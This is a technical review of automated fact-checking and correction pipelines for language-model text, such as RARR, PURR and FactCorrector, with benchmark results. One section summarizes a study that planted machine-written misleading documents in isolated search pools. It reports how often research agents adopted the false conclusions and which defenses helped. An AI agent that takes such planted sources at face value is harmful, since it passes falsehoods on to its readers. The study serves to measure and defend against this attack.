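*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, gives its checking model a third verdict, "insufficient". The model may call a claim refuted only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with it, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. The prompt includes three worked examples of this rule. Without the rule, a model tends to call claims refuted when the evidence just doesn't mention them, so it counts too many claims as false.

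This rule is sensible for ordinary web pages but too strict for a source that should be complete. If a text states that someone won a Nobel Prize and the official list of laureates doesn't include them, the list is good evidence against the claim.

### Testing models on silent evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested how models respond when the evidence doesn't address the claim. They took 300 claims from fact-checking organizations and gave models a packet of short passages for each. The models could answer that a claim was supported, that it was refuted, that the evidence conflicted, or that there was not enough information. In one condition, the researchers replaced the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims on related topics, so the appropriate answer was usually that there was not enough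 information.

Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27-billion version did so on 21. Most of these verdicts were refutations, 32 from the smaller model and 14 from the larger. Pavlíček and colleagues don't count them all as errors, because some passages may have been relevant by chance and the models may have answered from memory. The verdicts matched the fact-checkers' on 27 of the smaller model's 43 claims and 17 of the larger model's 21.

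Even a correct refutation from memory would cause trouble in RARR, though, because the edit model would receive an instruction to make the text agree with a snippet that doesn't contain the right answer.

One mistake came from a procedure that used the 9B model in several roles, first to propose quotations and then to audit them. The claim being checked was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the unrelated passages identified the source of a different statement as a prank website called React 365. The model quoted this passage as a refutation, although its only connection to the claim was the number 365, and then approved its own quotation.

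With the relevant evidence included, the larger model was right on fewer claims than the smaller one (156 against 186), mainly because it more often answered that there was not enough information. For example, one claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the larger one answered that there was not enough information.

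Whether this caution is harmful depends on what the corrector does with the verdict. RARR would leave the bacon sentence unchanged under either verdict, whereas a system that deletes unsupported claims would remove it even though it is true. Of 105 refuted claims, the smaller model recognized 74 and the larger 73. The larger model also produced fewer than half as many refutations from unrelated passages, so it looks like the better choice for a corrector that acts only on contradiction. The comparison is limited because both models ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off, and the researchers had developed the prompt on the 9B model.

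The smaller model recognized only 7 of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, and the larger model only 1. So even if RARR kept several snippets per question, the model might miss a disagreement between them.

### RARR without its agreement model

Gao and colleagues also ran RARR without the agreement model, so that every snippet led to an edit. The table shows the results, with attribution measured by auto-AIS.

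| Passages | Agreement model | Attribution after editing | Wording preserved | F1_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers (Natural Questions) | Yes | 54.9 | 89.6 | 68.1 |
| Factual answers (Natural Questions) | No | 50.6 | 82.6 | 62.8 |
| Reasoning (StrategyQA) | Yes | 45.1 | 89.9 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning (StrategyQA) | No | 46.9 | 83.4 | 60.0 |
| Dialogue replies | Yes | 29.4 | 80.2 | 43.1 |
| Dialogue replies | No | 28.8 | 72.0 | 41.2 |

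Removing the agreement model led to extra edits, which reduced preservation by 6.5 to 8.2 points on all three sets. On the factual answers, these edits also lowered attribution by 4.3 points.

On StrategyQA, attribution was 1.8 points higher and preservation 6.5 points lower without the agreement model, which left F1_AP unchanged at 60.0. The attribution gain may be partly noise. When Gao and colleagues ran the full system three times on the factual answers, attribution varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the gain is real, forced editing may correct some errors that the agreement model misses, or the editor may copy material from the snippets, which auto-AIS then counts as supported whether or not the change was justified.

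One forced edit shows the kind of mistake the agreement model prevents. A passage said that ocean currents had introduced the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The snippet, from a US government site on invasive species, described ships' ballast water as a major pathway for introducing nonindigenous marine species, but it mentioned neither this starfish nor the reef. Without the agreement model, the editor replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water". The passage had also called the starfish native to the reef, so a general statement about nonindigenous species was a particularly poor reason to change the claim.

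The full RARR system usually leaves well-supported text alone. It made no edit to 90% of the factual answers that had an attribution score above 0.9 before editing. These are the easy cases, because the high score means that RARR had already found snippets supporting nearly every sentence. The figure doesn't show how often RARR edits a true statement when its snippet is misleading or doesn't address the statement.

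### How accurate claim checkers are now

The standard test for this step is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labeled whether a document supports a claim. Checkers are usually scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Random guessing scores 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the best published average as 79.45%, from a 27-billion-parameter model called nimble-v4-max, as of November 15, 2026. Their own system combines three commercial models and scored 79.51% on all 29,320 test claims, which is effectively a tie. They founded the company that sells the system. On a sample of 2,992 claims, they also compared it with each of its component models:

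| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Small model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Small model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The four checkers have similar overall scores but make different mistakes. The small models miss about a third of unsupported claims, while the frontier model misses a fifth of them but wrongly rejects a fifth of supported ones. A checker with few false alarms may suit automatic editing better, because each false alarm can damage a true sentence. The combined system counts a contradiction only when two of its models agree. RARR could adopt the same rule, but it would require another model call.

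False alarms matter even more when most of the text is correct. One of the datasets, made up of summaries of CNN articles, has 501 supported claims and 57 unsupported ones. The combined system caught 33 of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 25 supported ones, so over 40% of its alarms were false. By the same calculation, about two-thirds of the system's alarms are false on RAGTruth, a much larger dataset in which over nine in ten claims are supported.

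A single wrong detail in a mostly correct text, like the wrong year in the pay-commission passage, is among the harder errors to catch. The CNN summaries often contain errors of this kind, and small model A caught just 21 of the 57 unsupported claims. The combined system did better partly because it checked summaries one sentence at a time, which favors narrow comparisons like those RARR makes with its questions. A rule that matched the numbers in a claim with those in its source worked less well, catching 29 unsupported claims but rejecting 107 supported ones.

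Accuracy also varies greatly with the material. The combined system scored about 91% on REVEAL, which consists of reasoning steps, and 60% on ExpertQA, where the other leading checkers did no better. Small models can do much worse than large ones. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 48.5 on the CNN summaries, and the 405-billion-parameter version scored 77.7. That paper's scores are not directly comparable with Hobbs and Hinson's. In it, GPT-4o scored 78.8 on ExpertQA, for example.

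None of these figures directly measures RARR's agreement model. LLM-AggreFact labels both contradicted claims and claims the document doesn't address as "unsupported", but RARR needs to distinguish between them. A checker could score well on the benchmark and still cause unnecessary edits if RARR treated every unsupported claim as contradicted.

### When the snippet misleads

Comparing answers can go wrong even when both the passage and the snippet are correct. An example passage in the RARR paper stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from September 8, 1988 to May 3, 1992. RARR found a snippet from the website of MeTV, a channel that shows old programs, inviting people to watch the series there. It then changed the passage to state that the series had aired on MeTV between those dates.

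NBC and MeTV are different answers to the question of which channel showed the series, but both can be correct because MeTV broadcast reruns much later. RARR tests whether two answers match, but answers contradict each other only if they can't both be true. The test works for a birth date, which has only one correct value, but fails for questions with several correct answers. The snippet also doesn't support the revised sentence, because it has no information about 1988 or 1992. A further check of the revised sentence against the snippet could have caught the mistake.

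False sources are a harder problem, because the agreement model may compare the texts correctly and still produce a bad edit. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied how such sources affect research agents, which plan a series of searches, read the results and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose one conclusion and confirmed by hand that it was false. Their system, MisKnow-Agent, then generated documents supporting these conclusions, and 5,933 remained after filtering. They put the documents in isolated search pools, never on the public web.

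They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. Reports counted as adopting the false conclusion only if they endorsed it, not if they just mentioned or rebutted it. Without misleading documents, adoption was 0%. Adding one raised it to an average of 54.7% across the six combinations. Adding more made little difference, with adoption at 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five.

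Timing mattered much more. With up to three documents available, average adoption was 40.5% when they appeared at the start of the research and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Later searches may let an agent find better evidence. RARR has little chance to do this because it may edit a sentence based on one snippet and never return to that point.

Documents attributed to prestigious institutions also had a higher adoption rate (61.0%) than those attributed to low-authority sources (46.2%). A document's position in the search results had almost no effect. Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply these documents as local files, so the test differs somewhat from one in which the agent finds them through a search.

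These failures occurred even though language models had identified the documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading, and three of the five also powered the agents. The perfect detection rate therefore results from this selection and doesn't show how well such models detect false documents in general. Checking was also easier than the agents' task, because the models judged one document at a time and their web searches couldn't return the other false documents, which had never been online.

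### Revising a report from the same sources

Zhu and colleagues then tried correcting the finished reports with a revision agent that resembles RARR and preserves each report's structure. It identifies the claims that matter to the conclusion, searches for evidence on each, keeps those that are supported, and corrects those that are contradicted. Unlike RARR's agreement model, it can also qualify or remove claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

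The revision agent used the same language model as the original agent and searched the same contaminated pool. In tests on DeerFlow, 60% to 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion without any defense, depending on the model. With the revision agent, 20% to 58% did. Claim-by-claim revision helped considerably with some models. The measure counts only endorsements of the false conclusion, so it doesn't show whether the agent also removed or weakened true statements.

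The contaminated pool is a likely reason for the remaining failures. A search about a false claim can easily return the document written to support it, and the revision agent may then mark the claim as supported. RARR would also leave the false claim in place and might cite the document as evidence in its attribution report.

The researchers also tried instructing the agent, before it began its research, to treat information as unverified until reliable sources confirmed it. This alone lowered adoption to between 37% and 57%. Combining the instructions with revision gave the lowest rates for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, as low as 15% for one of them. For Intern-S1-Pro, however, adoption was higher with both defenses (62%) than with the instructions alone (57%) or revision alone (58%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the revision agent may have found the misleading documents again and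 accepted them, undoing some of the benefit of the instructions.

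## Changing the text: small edits, deletion and rewriting

When RARR's agreement model finds a conflict between a snippet and the passage, the edit model rewrites the passage to match the snippet and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Both models are PaLM prompted with worked examples, and the edit model's prompt has seven.

### Naming the error first

In each example, the model identifies the error in the passage before rewriting it. For the nasal-cycle passage, it first writes that the switching time of 45 minutes is wrong, then copies the whole passage with "2 hours" instead. Gao and colleagues included the step of identifying the error because it helps keep the model from straying from the original text.

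*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers some evidence that specific feedback helps. Llama-2-7B revised 450 of its own answers using feedback from RAGLens, a detector of unsupported content. Revision corrected 29 faulty answers when the feedback reported only whether an answer contained such content, and 36 when it also identified the words that had triggered the detector. The difference is small, and the counts come from another version of the same detector.

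RARR's edit model is best at correcting names and numbers. In one draft, it changed the writer of the song "If She Knew What She Wants" from Henry Roth to Jules Shear. In another, it changed the year "God Save the Queen" became the British national anthem from 1745, when the song was first performed, to 1825, based on a page from Britannica.

RARR then checks the edited passage against the next snippet, so corrections to different details accumulate. The order of the snippets can matter. If two snippets give different dates for the same event, and the agreement model detects both conflicts, the passage ends up with the date from the snippet checked second, even if the first came from a better source.

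### A limit on the size of edits

The edit model sometimes rewrites so much of the passage that the result resembles the snippet more than the original. RARR therefore rejects any edit with a Levenshtein distance above 50 characters or above half the length of the original text. Rejecting an edit leaves the passage with a claim that the agreement model flagged as contradicting the evidence.

Some errors need a longer edit. One draft credited the song "It's My Party" to Walter Gold alone, while the snippet listed four writers. RARR inserted all four names, changed the year of publication from 1962 to 1963, and shortened the description of the singer Lesley Gore. Gao and colleagues present this as a necessary larger revision. But the edit changes well over 50 characters, so either RARR made it in several steps or the limit was looser in practice than the paper describes. One worked example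 in the edit prompt also exceeds the limit, replacing a description of the Havel-Hakimi algorithm, a procedure from graph theory, with a longer and quite different one.

The limit also rules out repairing a passage that rests on a false premise. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem when some of the explanations PaLM had written for questions from an online forum needed a complete rewrite.

A scoring rule can discourage large edits without banning them. Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, blank out one phrase of a claim at a time and ask a language model to fill the gap using retrieved evidence. The system chooses phrases that are relevant to the claim and unlike those it has already chosen, without first checking which of them is wrong. It then scores each resulting candidate $x'$ against the original claim $x$ and the evidence $E$:

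$$F(x') = \lambda \cdot \text{DocNLI}(x', E) + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{ROUGE-L}(x, x').$$

DocNLI estimates how far the evidence supports the candidate, ROUGE-L measures how much of the original wording survives in the same order, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The unchanged claim is also scored as a candidate. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a correction that scores 0.9 on both measures gets 0.9 overall, while an unchanged claim with support of 0.1 and overlap of 1 gets 0.55, so the system makes the correction. If the evidence supported both equally, the system would keep the original because its overlap is higher.

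The full version repeats this process with five different retrieval methods and takes a majority vote on the corrected claim, so one misleading search result has less influence than it would in RARR. Santra and colleagues tested the system on general claims from FEVER and on scientific claims. They report that it outperformed all the alternatives they tried, including trained correctors, by up to 14% on SARI, which compares the words a system adds, keeps and removes with those in a reference correction. They tested it on single claims, not on longer passages, where a correct edit to one sentence can make another wrong.

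### Homer Simpson's fingers

One question in RARR's tests is whether Homer Simpson needs the fingers of both hands to count to five. The draft answer was that Homer has five fingers and two hands, so he needs only one hand. RARR found an article stating that he has four fingers, and the edit model changed only the 5 to a 4. The revised text therefore gives Homer four fingers but still concludes that he can count to five on one hand.

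The edit improves attribution because the first sentence now has a source, and it barely affects preservation. But the conclusion, which followed from the draft's original premise, now contradicts the revised one. A reader who checks the attribution report will find good evidence for the four fingers and may therefore trust the conclusion more.

A later snippet is unlikely to fix the conclusion, since few web pages discuss how many hands a cartoon character needs for counting. The model could work out without a search that the corrected premise makes the conclusion wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest further editing for logical coherence.

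The edit prompt may have contributed to the mistake. In one of its worked examples, the original passage says that Phoenix Mills, an Indian company, was founded in 1854 and has a history of over 160 years. The edit corrects the founding year to 1905 but keeps the 160 years, which the company won't reach until 2065. An edit model that copies this pattern will correct a fact but leave claims that depend on it unchanged.

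### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

RARR changes a claim only when a snippet contradicts it. A corrector that also acts on unsupported claims has to decide whether to delete them or try to save part of them. Researchers at Leiden University compared three options in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (August 2026).

The experiment used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. A fine-tuned Llama-2 detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers. A program split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 50% were sent for repair.

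Deletion drops the claim. Replacement swaps the claim for the fragment of the source that shares the most words with it, or drops the claim if that fragment fails a check. Rewriting uses a smaller Qwen model to reword the claim, then tries replacement, and finally deletion, if the rewrite fails. The check looks for numbers, dates and names that don't occur in the source, then runs the verifier again on the new text.

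One summary made a claim about a woman's arrest and the prison sentence she could face. The source gave the possible prison sentence but not the date of the arrest.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original claim | She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. |
| After deletion | (nothing) |
| After replacement | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| After rewriting | She could face 15 years in prison. |

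Deletion removes the date but also the prison sentence, which the source supports. The other two repairs keep the prison sentence. RARR's rule would leave the whole claim in place because the source doesn't contradict March 26.

Replacement does worse when the source has nothing close to the claim. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements. The system replaced this with a complaint from the source that the menu was too scattered. The study's measures count the new sentence as retained content, even though it is about a different subject. Rewriting shortened the claim to say only that the ambiance was classy and casual.

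Even with the rewriting option, the system deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims, more than half. The model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 913 of them passed the check. The system replaced another 459 claims with source text.

Three judge models then labeled whether each answer contained unsupported content. The table shows how much of the answers' text remained and by how many percentage points the share of answers with unsupported content fell. For replacement, the figure for remaining text is calculated from the study's separate figures for clean and faulty answers.

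| Repair | Claims kept | Text kept | Drop (Qwen-2.5-32B) | Drop (Llama-3.1-70B) | Drop (Gemma-2-27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 62.0% | 64.3% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replacement | 71.6% | about 75% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 80.1% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion removing the most unsupported content and rewriting the least, but they disagreed widely about how much remained. After rewriting, Qwen flagged unsupported content in 65.2% of answers, Llama in 70.5% and Gemma in 97.7%. Gemma flagged more than 94% of answers in every condition, including the unedited originals, so any drop in its rate was small.

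Comparison with human annotations gives little reason to trust any of these levels. Annotators had found nothing unsupported in 176 of the 916 answers, but Qwen's judgments matched theirs on only 25.6% of these, Llama's on 21.6% and Gemma's on 2.3%. The direction of the effect is more reliable. In the RAGLens experiment, too, several model judges and human annotators gave different rates of unsupported content, but all gave lower rates after revision.

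Deletion's lead is partly due to the scoring method. A judge counts an answer as faulty if it finds even one unsupported phrase, and a shorter answer has fewer phrases that could be unsupported. The Leiden researchers didn't measure whether the repaired answers were useful, complete or fluent, so we can't tell from their results which repair a reader would prefer.

Deletion reduced the share of faulty answers, as judged by Qwen, by about 48 percentage points for both summaries and question answering, but by only 34 points for descriptions written from structured data. Those descriptions made up 63% of the answers, so they lower the overall reduction.

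### Repairs to answers marked clean

The system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators had marked as clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer in this group. Rewriting kept 90% of the text in these answers, compared with 75% for deletion.

The verifier explains most of this. Of the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, the verifier flagged 2,584. Annotators had marked only 1,035 of these as unsupported, a precision of 0.40. The verifier's recall was higher, as it caught 86% of the claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Deletion therefore removed about three claims that the annotators had accepted for every two that they had marked as unsupported.

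A stricter threshold would help only a little. If the system repaired only claims with a support probability below 10%, precision would rise to 0.46 and recall would fall to 0.79. The verifier was also much less certain about some kinds of answer, so the same 50% threshold sent half of the claims in question answering to repair but only a third of those in summaries. A separate threshold for each kind of answer might help, though the researchers didn't test this.

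Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original annotations with a refined version, which marks unsupported content in 676 answers that originally had none. The newly marked errors were most often generalizations that went beyond the source, followed by errors in numbers or logic. One error that the refined version marks is easy to miss: the source reported that 100 people had fallen ill (95 passengers and 5 crew members), but the model wrote that 100 passengers and 5 crew members had.

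The verifier's true precision is therefore probably higher than 0.40, but nobody has counted how many of the 176 clean answers the refined annotations would relabel. The 83.5% shows that the system rarely left an answer alone once the detector had flagged it. Without that count, we can't tell how often the system damaged a sound answer.

### Training a small editor

The models in these pipelines also differ greatly in size, and RARR's editing depended heavily on a large one. When the smaller, 62-billion-parameter PaLM wrote the questions, attribution on the factual answers hardly changed, but when it also did the editing, attribution fell by 4.7 points to 49.9. On dialogue replies, with the smaller model again writing the questions, attribution rose from 15.8 to 28.4 when the large model edited and to 21.9 when the small one did. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such a large model is expensive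 to use and suggest training a smaller one on synthetic data.

*PURR* (2023) describes an editor model that uses evidence to correct text. Training one requires many pairs of faulty and corrected passages, which are scarce, so PURR generates them. A large language model summarizes web pages on a question, then inserts plausible errors into the summary. A much smaller model, T5-large, receives the faulty summary with the web pages as evidence and learns to restore the original.

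In automatic scoring, PURR improved attribution more than RARR did. It also took about 2 seconds per statement, compared with about 40 for RARR, because a small trained editor needs far less computation than a large model that first works through a set of examples. These figures date from 2023, and both the prompted models and the small ones have improved since then, but the reason for the speed difference still holds.

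Inserted errors can also be used to train an editor on kinds of mistake that RARR tends to leave in the text. FAVA, the system in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), pairs a search component with an editor trained on synthetic errors. The editor marks each error with its type and corrects it where possible. In the researchers' early experiments, ChatGPT struggled to make such detailed edits from a prompt alone. A label for invented content would let an editor mark a nonexistent report for removal.

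Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) applied the method to financial documents in *FRED*. They inserted six types of error into answers from two financial datasets, for example by changing a bond's due date from September 2018 to August 2008. They then trained four small models to find and fix the errors. On the financial test set, their best model, a fine-tuned Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, identified the errors and their types with an F1 score of 93.8, compared with 71.9 for OpenAI's o3. Part of this lead probably comes from Phi-4 having learned the labels during training. When the models only had to decide whether a text contained an error, Phi-4 scored 97.5 and o3 scored 90.3.

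On the financial texts, the ranking of the edits depended on the judge. GPT-4 Turbo rated Phi-4's edits slightly higher than o3's, 91.4 to 91.0, while o3-mini rated o3's higher, 94.5 to 84.6. All three judges preferred o3's edits on general text from the FAVA dataset. Tan and colleagues describe o3 as another name for GPT-4o, which is a different OpenAI model, so it isn't certain which one they tested. They also work for the start-up that developed the editors.

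Like PURR, these tests rely on errors that another model inserted. When an editor is trained and tested on errors from the same process, its scores may not carry over to mistakes that models make by themselves.

### What a corrector teaches its successor

A more recent trained editor learned from the output of a full correction pipeline. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that splits an answer into single claims and retrieves web evidence for each. It links the claims and evidence in a network of support and contradiction, and uses this network to estimate the probability that each claim is true. A language model corrects claims with a probability below 50% and removes those at exactly 50%, which the evidence doesn't settle. The system keeps the new version only if a larger share of its claims has support than in the original.

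The IBM researchers used this pipeline to correct thousands of answers, half written by people on a Reddit forum and half written with deliberate errors by a language model. They then trained a 5-billion-parameter model on the results. This model needs only one call per correction, while the pipeline has to compare every claim with every piece of evidence. The table shows the gain in the share of supported claims on test answers from the same collection. Each figure is the change in that share divided by the average of the shares before and after correction.

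| Model used for grading | Full pipeline | Trained editor |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Granite-4.0-small | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.36 | 0.08 |

In the pipeline column, the same model makes and grades the corrections, which may inflate the pipeline's results. The trained editor is the same in every row, so its range from 0.08 to 0.25 comes largely from differences in grading. The trained editor's gains were smaller, but mostly not negative, on biographies and history questions, which it hadn't seen in training.

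This score also rewards deletion, but a small human evaluation checked both whether the pipeline corrected wrong claims and whether it preserved right ones. The evaluation covered 30 answers, with an average of 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims each. The pipeline corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. It failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct claims, and the rest were partly preserved or invalid. In an average answer, it therefore fixed about 1.6 incorrect claims and lost about 1.2 correct ones.

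In another test, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the pipeline 100 true claims along with evidence both for and against them. An ideal corrector would have left them all unchanged. As scored by a judge model, the pipeline kept the meaning of 87% of the claims when it ran on Mixtral, 78% on Granite and 60% on Llama.

These losses matter for the trained editor because its training examples came from the same pipeline. If a corrected answer leaves out a correct claim, the editor learns to remove similar claims. PURR avoids this problem because its training target is the original text, before errors were inserted.

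## What RARR gained, and on which texts it failed

Gao and colleagues ran RARR's main test on 150 passages of each of the three kinds of text used in their search-query tests: PaLM's factual answers, PaLM's reasoning passages, and LaMDA's replies continuing conversations from the QReCC dataset. They also prepared GPT-3 passages for the same three tasks, but the main results cover only PaLM and LaMDA.

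People judged attribution and whether the revision kept the original intent. Three raters judged each example in a pilot, but only one in the main test, so no second rating could offset an unusual judgement.

### Three editors compared

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, the editor trained on fact-checking data, and with LaMDA's own research-and-rewrite step. They gave EFEC the snippets that RARR had found, so comparing those two tests only the editing. LaMDA ran its own searches, so its scores before editing differ. LaMDA is also built to reply to a user, so they put the line "Tell me something interesting" before passages that weren't from a dialogue.

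In the table, F1_AP combines the human attribution score with both parts of preservation. The last column shows the F1_AP of an editor that changes nothing, calculated from the attribution before editing.

| Passages | Editor | Attribution before → after | Intent preserved | Wording preserved | F1_AP | F1_AP if left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 39.1 | 17.1 | 52.3 |
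| Factual answers | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 39.6 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 7.1 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 29.6 | 27.3 |
| Reasoning | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 89.9 | 45.9 | 39.4 |
| Dialogue replies | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 23.3 |
| Dialogue replies | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 27.6 |
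| Dialogue replies | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 80.1 | 41.5 | 23.3 |

RARR raised attribution by 8.0 points on the factual answers, 7.0 on the reasoning and 15.1 on the dialogue replies. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 13.7 points, which doesn't match its table. RARR was the only editor to beat the unedited text on all three sets.

Most sentences still lacked full support after RARR edited them. Raters found 64.6% of the content in the factual answers unsupported before editing and 56.6% afterwards, a reduction of about an eighth. In the dialogue replies, the unsupported share fell by about a sixth.

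Some of the claims left unsupported after editing were correct. One reasoning passage compares the heights of Mount Wycheproof, a very small Australian mountain, and Everest, and concludes that Edmund Hillary would have found Wycheproof easy. That conclusion will appear on hardly any web page. Reasoning passages often end with an inference like this, which probably keeps their attribution low however they are edited.

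### Why EFEC gained more attribution

EFEC raised attribution more than RARR did on every set, with a gain of 35.5 points on the dialogue replies. But it often condensed a passage into one sentence or dropped the later sentences, as it did with the pay-commission passage. *PURR* reports that EFEC kept less than half of the wording in most of the factual answers.

EFEC has this habit because Thorne and Vlachos trained it on FEVER's single-sentence claims, which never required it to return a paragraph. Gao and colleagues expect that it would do much better if its training data included longer passages.

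LaMDA had a different problem, because it had been trained to produce good replies, not to preserve a draft. When given the passage about India's pay commission, it wrote about the commission's recommendation to raise the minimum salary. Gao and colleagues say that neither system was designed for this task and that the comparison mainly illustrates that mismatch.

Comparing RARR with the unedited text is therefore more informative than comparing it with either baseline. RARR's F1_AP is 18.2 points higher than the unedited text's on the dialogue replies, but only 4.7 points higher on the factual answers and 6.5 on the reasoning.

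### How far RARR was from a human editor

To estimate the best possible score, Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until they judged every sentence supported. They preserved 88% of the text, for an F1_AP of 93.6, compared with RARR's 57.0. The estimate is somewhat generous because the same people edited and judged the answers.

RARR preserved about as much of the wording as the human editors did (89.6%), so too little editing can't be the main reason for the gap between them. The editors changed the parts that needed it and found sources for the rest.

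*PURR*'s researchers looked for the weak point in a very similar pipeline, in which a small trained model writes the questions. They took 20 factual answers whose attribution was still below 30% after editing and traced each failure to a component:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| The search missed the best evidence | 9 |
| The questions left out part of the passage | 7 |
| The editor made a mistake | 1 |
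| Other, such as a passage too vague to edit | 3 |

In one case, the draft named Bryce Dallas Howard as the voice of Cindy Lou Who's mother in the 2018 film *The Grinch*. The search didn't return a page that named the right actress, Rashida Jones, so the editor had no evidence of the error. The sample is only twenty cases and comes from *PURR*'s editor, not RARR's, but it is consistent with Gao and colleagues' suspicion that better research would bring much of the remaining improvement.

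### Did the revised text still do its job?

Attribution doesn't measure truth, but for two of the sets Gao and colleagues could check the text against known answers. They gave PaLM each factual question with the passage and had it extract a short answer. PaLM got the right answer roughly 5% more often from RARR's revisions than from the original passages.

This is the best evidence in the paper that RARR made texts more accurate as well as better sourced. But it covers only the fact in each passage that answers the question. The passages usually make several other claims, and a wrong edit to one of those wouldn't show up.

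On StrategyQA, Gao and colleagues gave PaLM the question and the reasoning and asked for a yes or no answer. Accuracy fell after revision with all three editors, by up to 2.6%. They suspect that misleading snippets caused the drop. Conclusions that RARR left unrevised, like the one about Homer Simpson's fingers, may also have contributed.

### The size of the model

RARR's automatically scored F1_AP also fell with the smaller PaLM. Using it for both the questions and the editing lowered the score by 2.7 points on the factual answers, 5.5 on the reasoning and 9.7 on the dialogue replies. Using it only for the questions lowered the score by 0.3, 4.0 and 1.8 points, respectively.

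Gao and colleagues conclude that model size matters more for the editor than for the question generator. That holds for the factual answers and the dialogue replies, but on the reasoning passages most of the loss from using a smaller model came from the questions. Working out what to check in an argument may be harder than spotting the names and dates in a factual answer.

An editor needs a large model only if it works from a prompt. *PURR*'s small trained editor scored 5.0, 2.7 and 5.5 points higher than RARR on F1_AP on the same three sets, also by automatic scoring. It was trained on about 6,000 examples that GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, generated for roughly $250. On several of the sets, it also outperformed GPT-3.5 used as a prompted editor. *PURR*'s editor processes all the snippets together, whereas RARR processes one at a time, so it can also combine evidence from different pages.

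### Texts that RARR barely improved

Gao and colleagues also tried RARR on two sets of texts they expected to be difficult. The first was news summaries by various models, taken from the SummEval collection. The second was explanations PaLM wrote for questions from ELI5, an online forum where people ask for simple answers. These texts were scored automatically, so the scores aren't comparable with the human ones.

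| Passages | Editor | Attribution before → after | Wording preserved | F1_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | EFEC | 17.9 → 34.6 | 20.9 | 26.0 |
| News summaries | LaMDA | 10.3 → 28.8 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| News summaries | RARR | 18.3 → 16.9 | 92.9 | 28.6 |
| Forum explanations | EFEC | 18.2 → 41.2 | 17.2 | 24.2 |
| Forum explanations | LaMDA | 19.9 → 40.1 | 31.2 | 35.1 |
| Forum explanations | RARR | 18.5 → 18.9 | 97.2 | 31.7 |

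On the news summaries, RARR's edits lowered attribution. Leaving the text unchanged would have scored an F1_AP of 30.9, better than RARR's 28.6. A search about a little-known person can find someone else with the same name, as with John Doe. An edit based on that page can then mix facts about two people in one sentence, which no source will support. EFEC and LaMDA had the same problem but replaced the summary with text on a different topic, so their higher attribution doesn't help a reader who wanted that summary.

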